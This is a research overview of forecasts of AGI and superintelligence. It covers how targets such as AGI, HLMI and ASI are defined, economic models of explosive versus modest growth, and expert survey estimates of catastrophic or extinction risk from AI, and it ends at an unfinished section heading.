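# Forecasting AGI and superintelligence: how large, how severe and how soon

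## What exactly are forecasters trying to predict?

AI forecasters try to estimate what artificial intelligence will be able to do, when, and what will follow. Researchers have made such estimates since the 1950s. Forecasters today survey AI experts, run prediction markets, extrapolate trends in computing power and test scores, and model how AI might speed up its own development. They focus on scale, severity and timelines. Scale is how much AI will change the economy, science and technology. Severity is how bad the harmful outcomes could be, up to human extinction. Timelines cover when a given level of AI will arrive and how fast AI will advance after that.

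Many economists expect very capable AI soon but don't expect it to cause an upheaval. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports predictions collected from 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, they gave a 61% chance that AI in 2030 would match a "moderate" or a "rapid" progress scenario. Even in the moderate scenario, AI completes coding tasks that take a person five days. Yet the economists forecast US growth of only about 2.5% a year out to 2050. Under the rapid scenario, in which AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, their median forecast rose to 3.5%. Their written reasons included slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, and ageing populations. The study's experts disagreed about growth mainly because they differed on what highly capable AI does to an economy, and much less because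 they differed on how fast AI improves.

In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also take seriously the possibility that human-level AI will be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone.

Severity is also a separate question from size and timing. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that systems well short of general intelligence could be dangerous in cybersecurity or biological research, so serious harm could come before human-level AI. People who expect a good outcome may also see a risk of a very bad one. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. About two thirds thought good outcomes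 from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

### The targets

The most familiar target is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a term people use so loosely that some think it is already here. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, observed in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. Huang had made the claim before, defining AGI as an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He put the odds of 100,000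 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

Part of the confusion is that "AGI" combines two properties, generality and level of intelligence. Musser separates them in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, noting that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Someone who cares only about generality can date AGI to those early models, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google does, but forecasters nearly always require a level of performance too.

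OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on something observable, performance on paid tasks, but Sarma and colleagues note that it doesn't specify which tasks count or how many make up "most". This report uses a similar definition. Unless otherwise qualified, "AGI" here means AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people.

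A survey question needs more precise wording. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts). In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute asked the panel about a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system would have to do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is much harder to achieve than the charter's AGI, so a date predicted for one does not apply to the other.

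High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the main forecasting target in surveys of AI researchers. Grace and colleagues say it exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Every task" includes wiring a house and performing surgery as well as office work, and "more cheaply" excludes a machine that matches a surgeon but costs ten times as much. Respondents may ignore tasks for which being human is itself the qualification, such as serving on a jury. They are also asked to consider whether the machines could be built, not whether anyone has adopted them.

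*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports an earlier survey in the same series and uses the same core wording, so its results can be compared with the later ones. Other surveys use the name for easier targets. In the 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), one group of respondents answered questions about machines that collectively beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. An older definition, from the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, requires only that machines carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Sarma and colleagues use the name for both this definition and the every-task one, in different chapters.

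The researcher surveys' other general target is full automation of labour, which arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, again meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply. In the 2023 survey, the median dates for full automation and HLMI are almost 70 years apart, though one would expect them to be about the same because an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's wording expressly excludes, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some of their respondents read it the same way.

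Forecasters who build detailed models of AI development favour top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) as a milestone. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines it as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Sarma and colleagues rank TED-AI above HLMI, which is right for the "typical human" version of HLMI. The ranking is less clear for the every-task version, because TED-AI requires more skill but excludes physical work and has no cost requirement.

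Superintelligence, or ASI, is more capable than AGI. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the word its usual meaning, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition doesn't specify how many humans the system must outperform. Genewein and colleagues define ASI as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, while taking perhaps a tenth of the time. The 2010 limit prevents the experts from building an ASI to solve the problem for them. Their AGI is only about as good as the median human at most cognitive tasks. A system at expert level in all areas falls between the two, and this is roughly the level of TED-AI.

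| Target | Whom AI must match or beat | At what | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (Genewein and colleagues) | Median human | Most cognitive tasks | None |
| AGI (OpenAI) | Humans | Most economically valuable work | None |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | 90th-percentile professional | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job | Five times human labour |
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Human workers | Every task, physical ones included | Cheaper than people |
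| Full automation of labour (Grace and colleagues) | Human workers | Every occupation | Cheaper than people |
| TED-AI (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*) | Top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | None |
| ASI (Genewein and colleagues) | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Virtually all tasks and domains | None |

Transformative AI is defined by its effect rather than by a level of ability, so it does not fit on such a scale. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) used the term for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted an inclusive term that could cover systems lacking many human abilities. An AI that could do little except speed up a few sciences enormously might therefore qualify. AGI would not qualify if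 it spread slowly and changed little.

This breadth makes the definition vague. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. Modellers often replace it with a number, such as a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth. Starting from 2.5% a year, growth would have to reach 25%, but the economists' 80% range for US growth in 2050, assuming rapid AI progress, was 1% to 7%.

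### Capability, deployment and transformation

A forecaster must also decide how widely the change has to spread before it counts. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. Capability existence begins when a system with the given ability first exists anywhere, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment comes when people have built that ability into widely used products and workflows. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or geopolitics become large enough to measure.

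Computer scientists usually forecast what AI will be able to do, while economists usually forecast how it will transform the economy. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. They would disagree only if the computer scientist also thought the effects must follow within a few years, or if the economist doubted that AGI would arrive by 2030.

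How long the stages will take is uncertain. In American manufacturing, productivity rose across the sector two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. A sufficiently capable AI might also help deploy itself.

Most of the targets above belong to the capability stage. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI is closer to the deployment stage, since it requires the system to be on sale, and transformative AI belongs to the last stage by definition. Which stage matters depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues would tie security measures to capability, because a dangerous system can do harm before many people have it, while labour and education policy can follow economic effects.

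### What forecasters measure

Forecasts of AI capability use a few technical terms. A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training uses data to adjust those numbers so that the model's outputs improve. Compute is the computing power used to develop and run models, and forecasters count it in arithmetic operations. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Effective compute is the physical compute multiplied by that gain in efficiency.

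A benchmark is a standard set of test problems with a scoring rule. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. A time horizon instead measures the length of task that a model completes in 50% of attempts, where length is the time skilled humans would take. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes to do a task that takes them two hours. The 50% success rate is a choice, and the institute's panel also forecasts horizons at 80%, which are shorter for the same model.

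### How to read a forecast

A careful forecast of an arrival date is a probability distribution that gives, for each year, the chance that the event will have happened by then. The median is the year in which that chance reaches 50%. Grace and colleagues asked each researcher for three points on such a curve, fitted a smooth curve through them, and averaged the curves. For HLMI, the average reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The 2047 date made the headlines, but anyone who planned around it alone would have ignored a 10% chance of arrival within about four years of the survey.

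Curves of this kind are usually lopsided, because the event cannot happen before today but may be centuries away. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reported a 10% chance of full automation of labour within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122 years. With a distribution that wide, the median depends heavily on how much weight people give to very distant dates, and it can shift while the near-term odds stay the same or move the other way. Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, for example, the 50% date for full automation moved earlier while the 10% date moved later. Compounding growth widens the spread further, because a small error in the growth rate becomes a large error after a decade. Genewein and colleagues warn that the mean or median may then be of little use to a decision-maker.

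"Median" can mean the middle of one person's distribution or the middle answer in a group. A panel's headline date is often both, the median expert's median year. Grace and colleagues instead average respondents' whole curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, an AI Impacts reanalysis of these surveys, found that switching from averaging to taking medians has a large effect on the combined curve. The analyst had very low confidence that the switch was an improvement, but was much more confident that surveys should show the range of individual answers.

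Many forecasts are conditional, which means they hold only on some assumption. The HLMI dates assume that science continues without major negative disruption, so they leave out the delay that a war or a collapse in research might cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave its AGI date in two parts. The median expert saw an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. It is easy to quote this as "experts expect AGI by 2050". But half of 80% is 40%, so the overall chance by 2050 is about two in five, and the overall chance reaches one half only in the late 2050s. (The sum is rough, because it multiplies medians from different people.)

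The event being forecast can also differ from what the headline suggests. For vague targets such as AGI, the institute asks its panellists to predict what the panel will later say, and "AGI exists" means that more than half of them agree it does. Early write-ups of the panel's first results, including *Introducing LEAP*, presented one such answer as the probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, and the institute corrected the wording after readers criticised it. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to the world of 2030. An expert could give that answer if they were certain the panel would split, or if they saw a 23% chance that it would choose the rapid scenario unanimously.

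## How large could the change be, and how quickly would the economy feel it?

Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expect US growth of only about 3.5% a year even if AI progresses rapidly. Other researchers, including some economists, think that AI able to replace workers could make the world economy grow by 30% a year. World output doubles every 23 years at 3% annual growth, roughly the current rate, but would double in less than three years at 30%. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, used 30% as the threshold for "explosive growth", and later researchers have kept it.

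Both camps use much the same equations. They disagree about how much the work AI can't do would hold back everything else, and how long organisations would take to adopt AI.

### Why growth might explode

Davidson began with the very long-run history of growth in world output, which first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. One explanation is a feedback loop between ideas and people. Better farming produced more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas. The loop is powerful because any number of people can use an idea at once. Twice as many workers in twice as many factories make twice as much, and with better designs they make more than twice as much. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

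The loop between output and population broke in about 1880, when families in the richest countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose. Extra output then raised incomes without increasing the population, and growth in income per person in the leading economies settled at about 2% a year. AI that can replace workers would restore the loop, because companies could spend their profits on building more AI workers, whose output would pay for still more. Some of these AI workers would also do research.

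The historical evidence for this loop is thin. Estimates of ancient output are very uncertain, and most papers on long-run growth describe a single jump around the Industrial Revolution, with no steady acceleration before or after it. Davidson cites a comparison of five regions that developed in isolation. They ranked in the same order by technology in 1500 as by population in 10,000 BCE, as the loop would imply. But five cases are weak evidence, and Eurasia probably also had better plants and animals to domesticate. Davidson put the chance of explosive growth at more than one in three if AI could do every job more cheaply than people, and at more than 10% overall by 2100. Without such AI, he expected growth to slow as population growth slowed.

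The argument does not depend on ancient history, however. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, found that standard models of modern growth give the same result once machines can do people's work. In that case output, Y, depends only on the stock of ideas, A, and the stock of machines, K:

Y = A × K^β

If β is 1, doubling the machines doubles output. A lower β means that something else, such as land, is scarce. The economy can invest output in both machines and research, but ideas get harder to find. For the US economy, a 1% rise in research effort eventually raises productivity by only about 0.32%. Growth still accelerates if β + 0.32 is greater than 1, which means β must be above 0.68.

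Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could reach 30% a year without new ideas if AI workers are cheap enough to build. In their model, each worker can cost no more than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They put the cost at about $15,000, using 2023 chip prices and an estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations per second. At that price, the economy would need to save 20% of its output, which Western countries have often done. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the economy would have to save everything it produced. Cheaper chips would lower the required savings rate, but the calculation leaves out robot bodies, and an industrial robot costs around $100,000.

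They concluded that the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century were about even. They thought regulation could delay it but was unlikely to prevent it, because the incentives not to cooperate would be so strong. From the 1780s to the 1840s, for example, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but smugglers took workers and machines abroad anyway.

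In some of these models, such as those in Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the growth rate rises without limit if machines produce all goods while technology keeps improving. If machines also do all the research, output becomes infinite by a fixed date. For example, if output takes 20 years to double, then 10, then 5, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years. No real economy can do this. Davidson answers that such a model stops applying near physical limits but may still be informative before then.

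*GATE* (2025) sets out a more detailed model, built by the research group Epoch AI. In the model, investment pays for chips and research, which together increase effective compute. Effective compute determines what share of work tasks AI can do. Automating tasks raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that, with the model's default settings, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI does only 30% of tasks, while growth above 30% a year requires AI to do 50% to 70% of them.

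Some of GATE's simplifications probably make its projected growth too fast. In the basic version, a single planner with perfect foresight decides all investment for the common good, and AI developers never run short of data. But the model also leaves out any effect of AI on science and technology outside AI itself, which lowers its projected growth.

### Bottlenecks

Imagine an economy with two equally important kinds of work, such as writing software and nursing. The value of unlimited software depends on how well it can make up for a shortage of nursing. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, enough of one kind of work can replace the other entirely. If it is below 1, both are essential. At 0.5, output is

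Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/X₁ + 0.5/X₂)

where X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of each kind of work. If both start at 1, output is 1. When software becomes unlimited, its term in the formula falls to zero and output rises to 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2. An infinite supply of half of everything the economy needs has only doubled output. If 90% of tasks become unlimited while the rest stay fixed, output is 1 ÷ 0.1, a tenfold rise.

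People needn't stay where they are, though. If AI takes over 90% of tasks, the workers who did them can move to the remaining 10%, which then get ten times as much labour each. Output rises 100-fold, as Erdil and Besiroglu calculate. The same arithmetic at other elasticities gives very different results:

| Elasticity of substitution | Half of tasks unlimited | 90% unlimited | 90% unlimited and workers move |
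|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |

The result therefore depends heavily on a number that economists know only roughly. Erdil and Besiroglu take a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from research on how easily capital replaces labour in the US economy. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses 0.3 for substitution between tasks. All these figures come from economies in which people did most of the work. Unlimited output on automated tasks is also an extreme assumption. If AI supplies only nine times as much work as people do now, total output can rise no more than tenfold, even if every task is automated.

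There is good evidence that bottlenecks have slowed growth before. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, an essay in The Gradient that is sceptical of explosive growth, gives the example of televisions and food. Technology made both much cheaper, but they are poor substitutes for healthcare and education, where productivity has barely improved. People therefore spend a growing share of their income on these services. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

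A model by Aghion and colleagues helps to explain why two centuries of automation have not caused explosive growth. In it, the economy automates a constant fraction of its remaining tasks every year. Growth is steady, and workers keep about two thirds of all income even as their share of tasks shrinks towards zero, because the tasks they still do are essential and expensive.

Jones and Tonetti apply the idea to AI. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so with an elasticity of 0.5, doing all of its tasks infinitely well would raise output by only about 2%. They assume that cognitive work a person could do remotely accounts for a third of output. Making all of it unlimited would add 18% to output at an elasticity of 0.3 and 50% at 0.5. These estimates hold everything else fixed, so they leave out workers who change jobs and any effect of abundant cognitive work on research.

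Their simulations also include the effect on research. If automation continues as it has in the past, US growth rises from 2% a year to just 2.5% by 2075. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) uses the same logic to conclude that the large gains come late, after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

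These simulations are weakest in their historical data. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate how quickly American industries had automated their tasks, a step they call "heroic". They infer from its answers that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people on a given task. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

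Some critics accept the framework but expect automation to happen sooner. The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) responds to a version of the model in which growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario. Its author expects growth of at least 30% by then.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that automating just 13% of tasks across the economy would be enough to produce explosive growth, and that automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in computer hardware research counts for about ten times as much as automating one in ordinary production, because hardware research has had unusually good returns. But the 13% figure assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, which removes bottlenecks altogether. The researchers say they consider bottlenecks important. They also find that AI could produce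 explosive growth despite them if it takes over new tasks quickly enough.

| Source | Growth | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu, model without new ideas | Over 30% a year | AI replaces workers at about $15,000 each; the economy saves 20% of output |
| Aghion and colleagues | Rises without limit | Machines do every task, or a large enough share if the elasticity is 1 |
| *GATE*, default settings | Over 20%, then over 30% | AI does 30% of tasks, then 50–70% |
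| Davidson and colleagues | Accelerates without limit | AI does 13% of tasks; no bottlenecks |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pace | 2.5% in 2075 | Automation continues as in the past; elasticity of 0.3 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry pace | Nearly 10% in 2040 | Machines everywhere improve as fast as in computing; elasticity of 0.3 |

### Low estimates for the next decade

These models mostly concern AI that can take over a large share of all work. In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu asked the narrower question of how much AI would add to productivity within ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect, nearly 5%, by the average cost saving on those tasks, about 14%. The result is a gain of about 0.7% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

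According to Jones and Tonetti, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points a year, about ten times his figure. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) quotes an earlier, higher estimate from the bank Goldman Sachs. The bank put the gain in US labour productivity at just under 1.5 points a year for ten years after widespread adoption, similar to the boost from the electric motor or the personal computer.

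Even Goldman's figure would leave US growth below 4% a year. The estimates differ so much mainly because nobody knows how many tasks AI will do, or how much it will save on each. Acemoglu based his share of tasks on a 2023 assessment of what language models could help with, and AI has since become far more capable. He also left out any acceleration of science, which he thought unlikely to matter within ten years. His estimate is a reasonable guide to the effects of AI that helps with a few tasks, but a poor guide to those of AI that can do most of them.

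### What digital minds gain from more compute

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with more compute:

- **Input and output.** A language model can already read several books in seconds.
- **Thinking speed.** More compute lets an AI work through a problem faster, or try many approaches at once.
- **Memory.** An AI's working memory can be far larger than a person's, and current models have memorised large parts of the internet.
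- **Change of hardware.** An AI can move to a faster or more efficient computer.
- **Exact copying.** Its owner can duplicate it, memories included, and start or stop copies as demand changes.
- **Shared learning.** Copies can exchange records of their experience, or combine what each has learned directly.

The ability to copy an AI probably matters most for the economy. An employer can't hire ten thousand copies of an outstanding engineer, and each new engineer takes decades to raise and educate. An AI developer pays for training once and can then run as many copies of its best system as its computers allow. But brains may use energy more efficiently, and an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person still has to wait for laboratory experiments to finish.

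Genewein and colleagues argue that cheap cognitive work could transform society even if AI never became more capable than it is now. They call this "Cognitive Industrialization". The amount of computation a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold each year, and better algorithms cut the compute needed to run a model of a given ability to roughly a third of the previous year's level. On a conservative estimate, these trends together cut the cost of a fixed AI workload to a quarter of what it was a year earlier. A job that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten. The prices AI companies charge for a given level of performance have fallen even faster, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year depending on the study.

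Almost anyone could then afford work that only the richest companies can afford today. Genewein and colleagues give examples from 2026, including an AI project that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Another AI system found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted fixes for them. Factories made cloth a standard product that buyers could get from any supplier, and cheap AI would do the same for a large amount of thinking.

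The savings may be smaller in practice. In cybersecurity, for example, attackers and defenders both need the best available models, so falling prices may lead both sides to use them more. AI companies may also use much of their extra compute for research instead of for serving customers.

Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited cognitive work would raise output by 18% to 50%. Spread over ten years, that is roughly 2 to 4 extra percentage points of growth a year, which would be extraordinary by modern standards but well short of explosive. For a much larger gain, the cognitive work would also have to make physical work more productive. Aghion and colleagues show that this could happen if a superintelligent AI invented better ways to do physical tasks, but they caution that the equation they use for this may be wrong.

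Robots are the most direct route to faster growth. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, cites a calculation by Epoch AI that a general-purpose robot costing less than $10,000 would raise growth to 30% a year in a standard model. The article suggests that the factories that now build 90 million cars a year could instead build between 100 million and 1 billion human-sized robots. It expects that without robots, extra AI workers would become less and less useful until each new chip earned less than it cost. It also describes feedback loops in chip production, where AI workers earn money that pays for more chips, and in AI research itself.

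### How quickly would organisations change?

A large gain in output produces explosive growth only if it arrives quickly. A tenfold rise means growth of 26% a year if it takes ten years, but 6% a year if it takes 40.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They expect large effects, since by "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They distinguish invention from adoption. Researchers may be inventing methods very quickly, but that does little to speed up hospital procurement or changes in the law.

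Electricity is the main historical example of a delay between adopting a technology and gaining much from it. When factory owners first replaced steam engines with electric motors, they gained little, because they kept buildings designed around a central engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. The large gains came after they gave machines their own motors, rearranged the factory floor around the flow of production, and trained workers and managers for the new system. These changes took about 40 years.

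Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They describe a widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that missed two thirds of cases when researchers tested it in practice. Failures like that give organisations good reason to be careful. Some knowledge also comes only from real-world experience, such as clinical trials, and thinking harder can't speed that up.

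In August 2024, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, which produces text and images, but most used it rarely. It assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

Software needs no new buildings and can be delivered over the internet in seconds, but adopting it can still require reorganisation, which was most of the factory owners' difficulty. 80,000 Hours makes the stronger argument that digital workers could spread much faster than earlier technologies because they could take over existing jobs as they stand. An employer doesn't redesign the office when a new accountant joins. If AI could read the same files, attend the same meetings and answer to the same manager, much of the slow reorganisation would be unnecessary.

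Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will work in this way soon, so the dispute about adoption is partly about capability. Today's AI often needs people to break up the work, supply the background and check the results, which makes it more like the electric motor. The more of this it can do itself, the less useful the comparison becomes. Some delays would remain even then. For example, a hospital would still need to know who is liable for an AI doctor's mistakes.

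### Checking the two views against the economy

Revenue growth at the leading AI companies supports the view that change will be rapid. According to 80,000 Hours, their revenues have grown four- to fivefold a year, while their computing power has grown three- to fourfold. So far, then, extra chips have more than paid for themselves, as the chip feedback loop requires.

If an industry's annual revenue started at $50 billion and quadrupled every year, it would pass $3 trillion in three years, about a tenth of US output. So either AI revenue growth will slow sharply within a few years, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, or AI will become a visible part of GDP.

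GDP figures support the slower view for now. GATE's default scenario has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, nearly eight times its usual rate of around 3%. That forecast astonished the two economists who discuss the model in the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. If growth falls far short of it, that would be strong evidence against the model's default timing, but weaker evidence against its claim about what happens once AI does 30% of tasks. Growth in Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry scenario also exceeds actual growth, starting at 4.2% a year, about twice the US trend. Investors in financial markets don't appear to expect faster growth either, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges.

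However, GDP may be slow to reflect even a very large change. When the price of something collapses, its share of the economy can shrink while people use far more of it, as happened with food. If AI makes a type of legal or programming work a thousand times cheaper, that work may almost disappear from the national accounts. The number of tasks AI does, and how quickly that number is rising, would show the change earlier.

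Employment is hard to interpret for a similar reason. If bottlenecks are strong, automating some tasks makes the remaining ones more valuable, so transformative AI could raise wages before it causes unemployment. Many people would nonetheless take rising unemployment as its first sign and healthy wages as evidence against it. 80,000 Hours expects wages to boom at first, including in many manual jobs, before AI and robots can do everything. GATE doesn't settle the matter, because its users must choose between two extremes, in which displaced workers either move smoothly into the remaining tasks or never work again. A strong job market is therefore compatible with both slow adoption and the early stages of an explosion. Evidence that workers were running out of tasks to move into would be much harder to reconcile with the "normal technology" view.

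## How severe could the harm be, and how do experts put numbers on it?

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). A few months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked its panel about a less extreme event, in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population. The median AI expert gave that a 2% chance by 2050, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. AI that killed everyone within a decade would also meet the panel's definition, so anyone who agrees with Hubinger should give the panel's event more than a 10% chance. Hubinger and the median expert therefore disagree about the danger itself. Other published estimates differ because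 they concern different outcomes or deadlines, or because of question wording.

### Which outcome, and by when

Forecasts of severe harm cover large loss of life, permanent loss of human control, and extinction. Loss of life is the easiest to define, but forecasters set the threshold at very different levels. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Noetel (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, defining a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. The experts judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could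 Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

The institute's median expert gave only a 0.3% chance that a tenth of humanity, or about 830 million people, would die by 2030. The two results are compatible, because a cyberattack on banks could cost $100 billion without killing anyone.

Most people might survive a permanent loss of control, or disempowerment, but be unable to decide humanity's future. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This prediction differs from Hubinger's. Loss of control could also come gradually. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes abrupt, "decisive" risks from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until it collapses.

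One person's estimate can vary a great deal depending on the outcome being estimated. In 2023 Christiano gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance of the broader possibility that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in some way in the same period. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives only the 46% figure for Christiano in its list of individual estimates, which range from below 0.01% for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It warns that the people listed mean different things by "doom".

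### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about very bad outcomes since 2016. Its *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that the median respondent in both the 2016 and 2022 surveys gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". AI Impacts has also asked more directly for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

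The newest survey dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, says that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received responses to about 10% of them, and analysed 1,580 answers. The median answer to the same question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

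The doubling of the median makes the change look larger than it was, since the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, and in 2023 between 38% and 51% of the respondents Grace and colleagues surveyed, depending on the question's wording, had already answered at least 10%. A small shift in opinion could therefore move the median from one round number to the next.

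The wording of the question affects the answers in odd ways. Each respondent in 2023 saw one of three versions. Adding the deadline "within the next 100 years" lowered the mean to 14.4%, as one would expect. Another version asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI. This is just one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the answers should have been lower, but the mean rose to 19.4% and the median to 10%. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. The public is even more sensitive to phrasing. In one experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, the public's median estimate of extinction risk was 5% with one phrasing and one in 15 million with another.

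Researchers who worry about AI may also be more likely to answer. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the 2023 results, Christiano considered the case in which they were three times as likely to respond. The share of all researchers giving at least 10% would then be about 20%, rather than the 40% the survey suggested. The 2024 survey may also be biased in the other direction, because it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

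Self-selected groups can give far higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the question to attendees of an event on the subject at Harvard, whose median answer beforehand was in the 40–60% range.

### Superforecasters and AI experts

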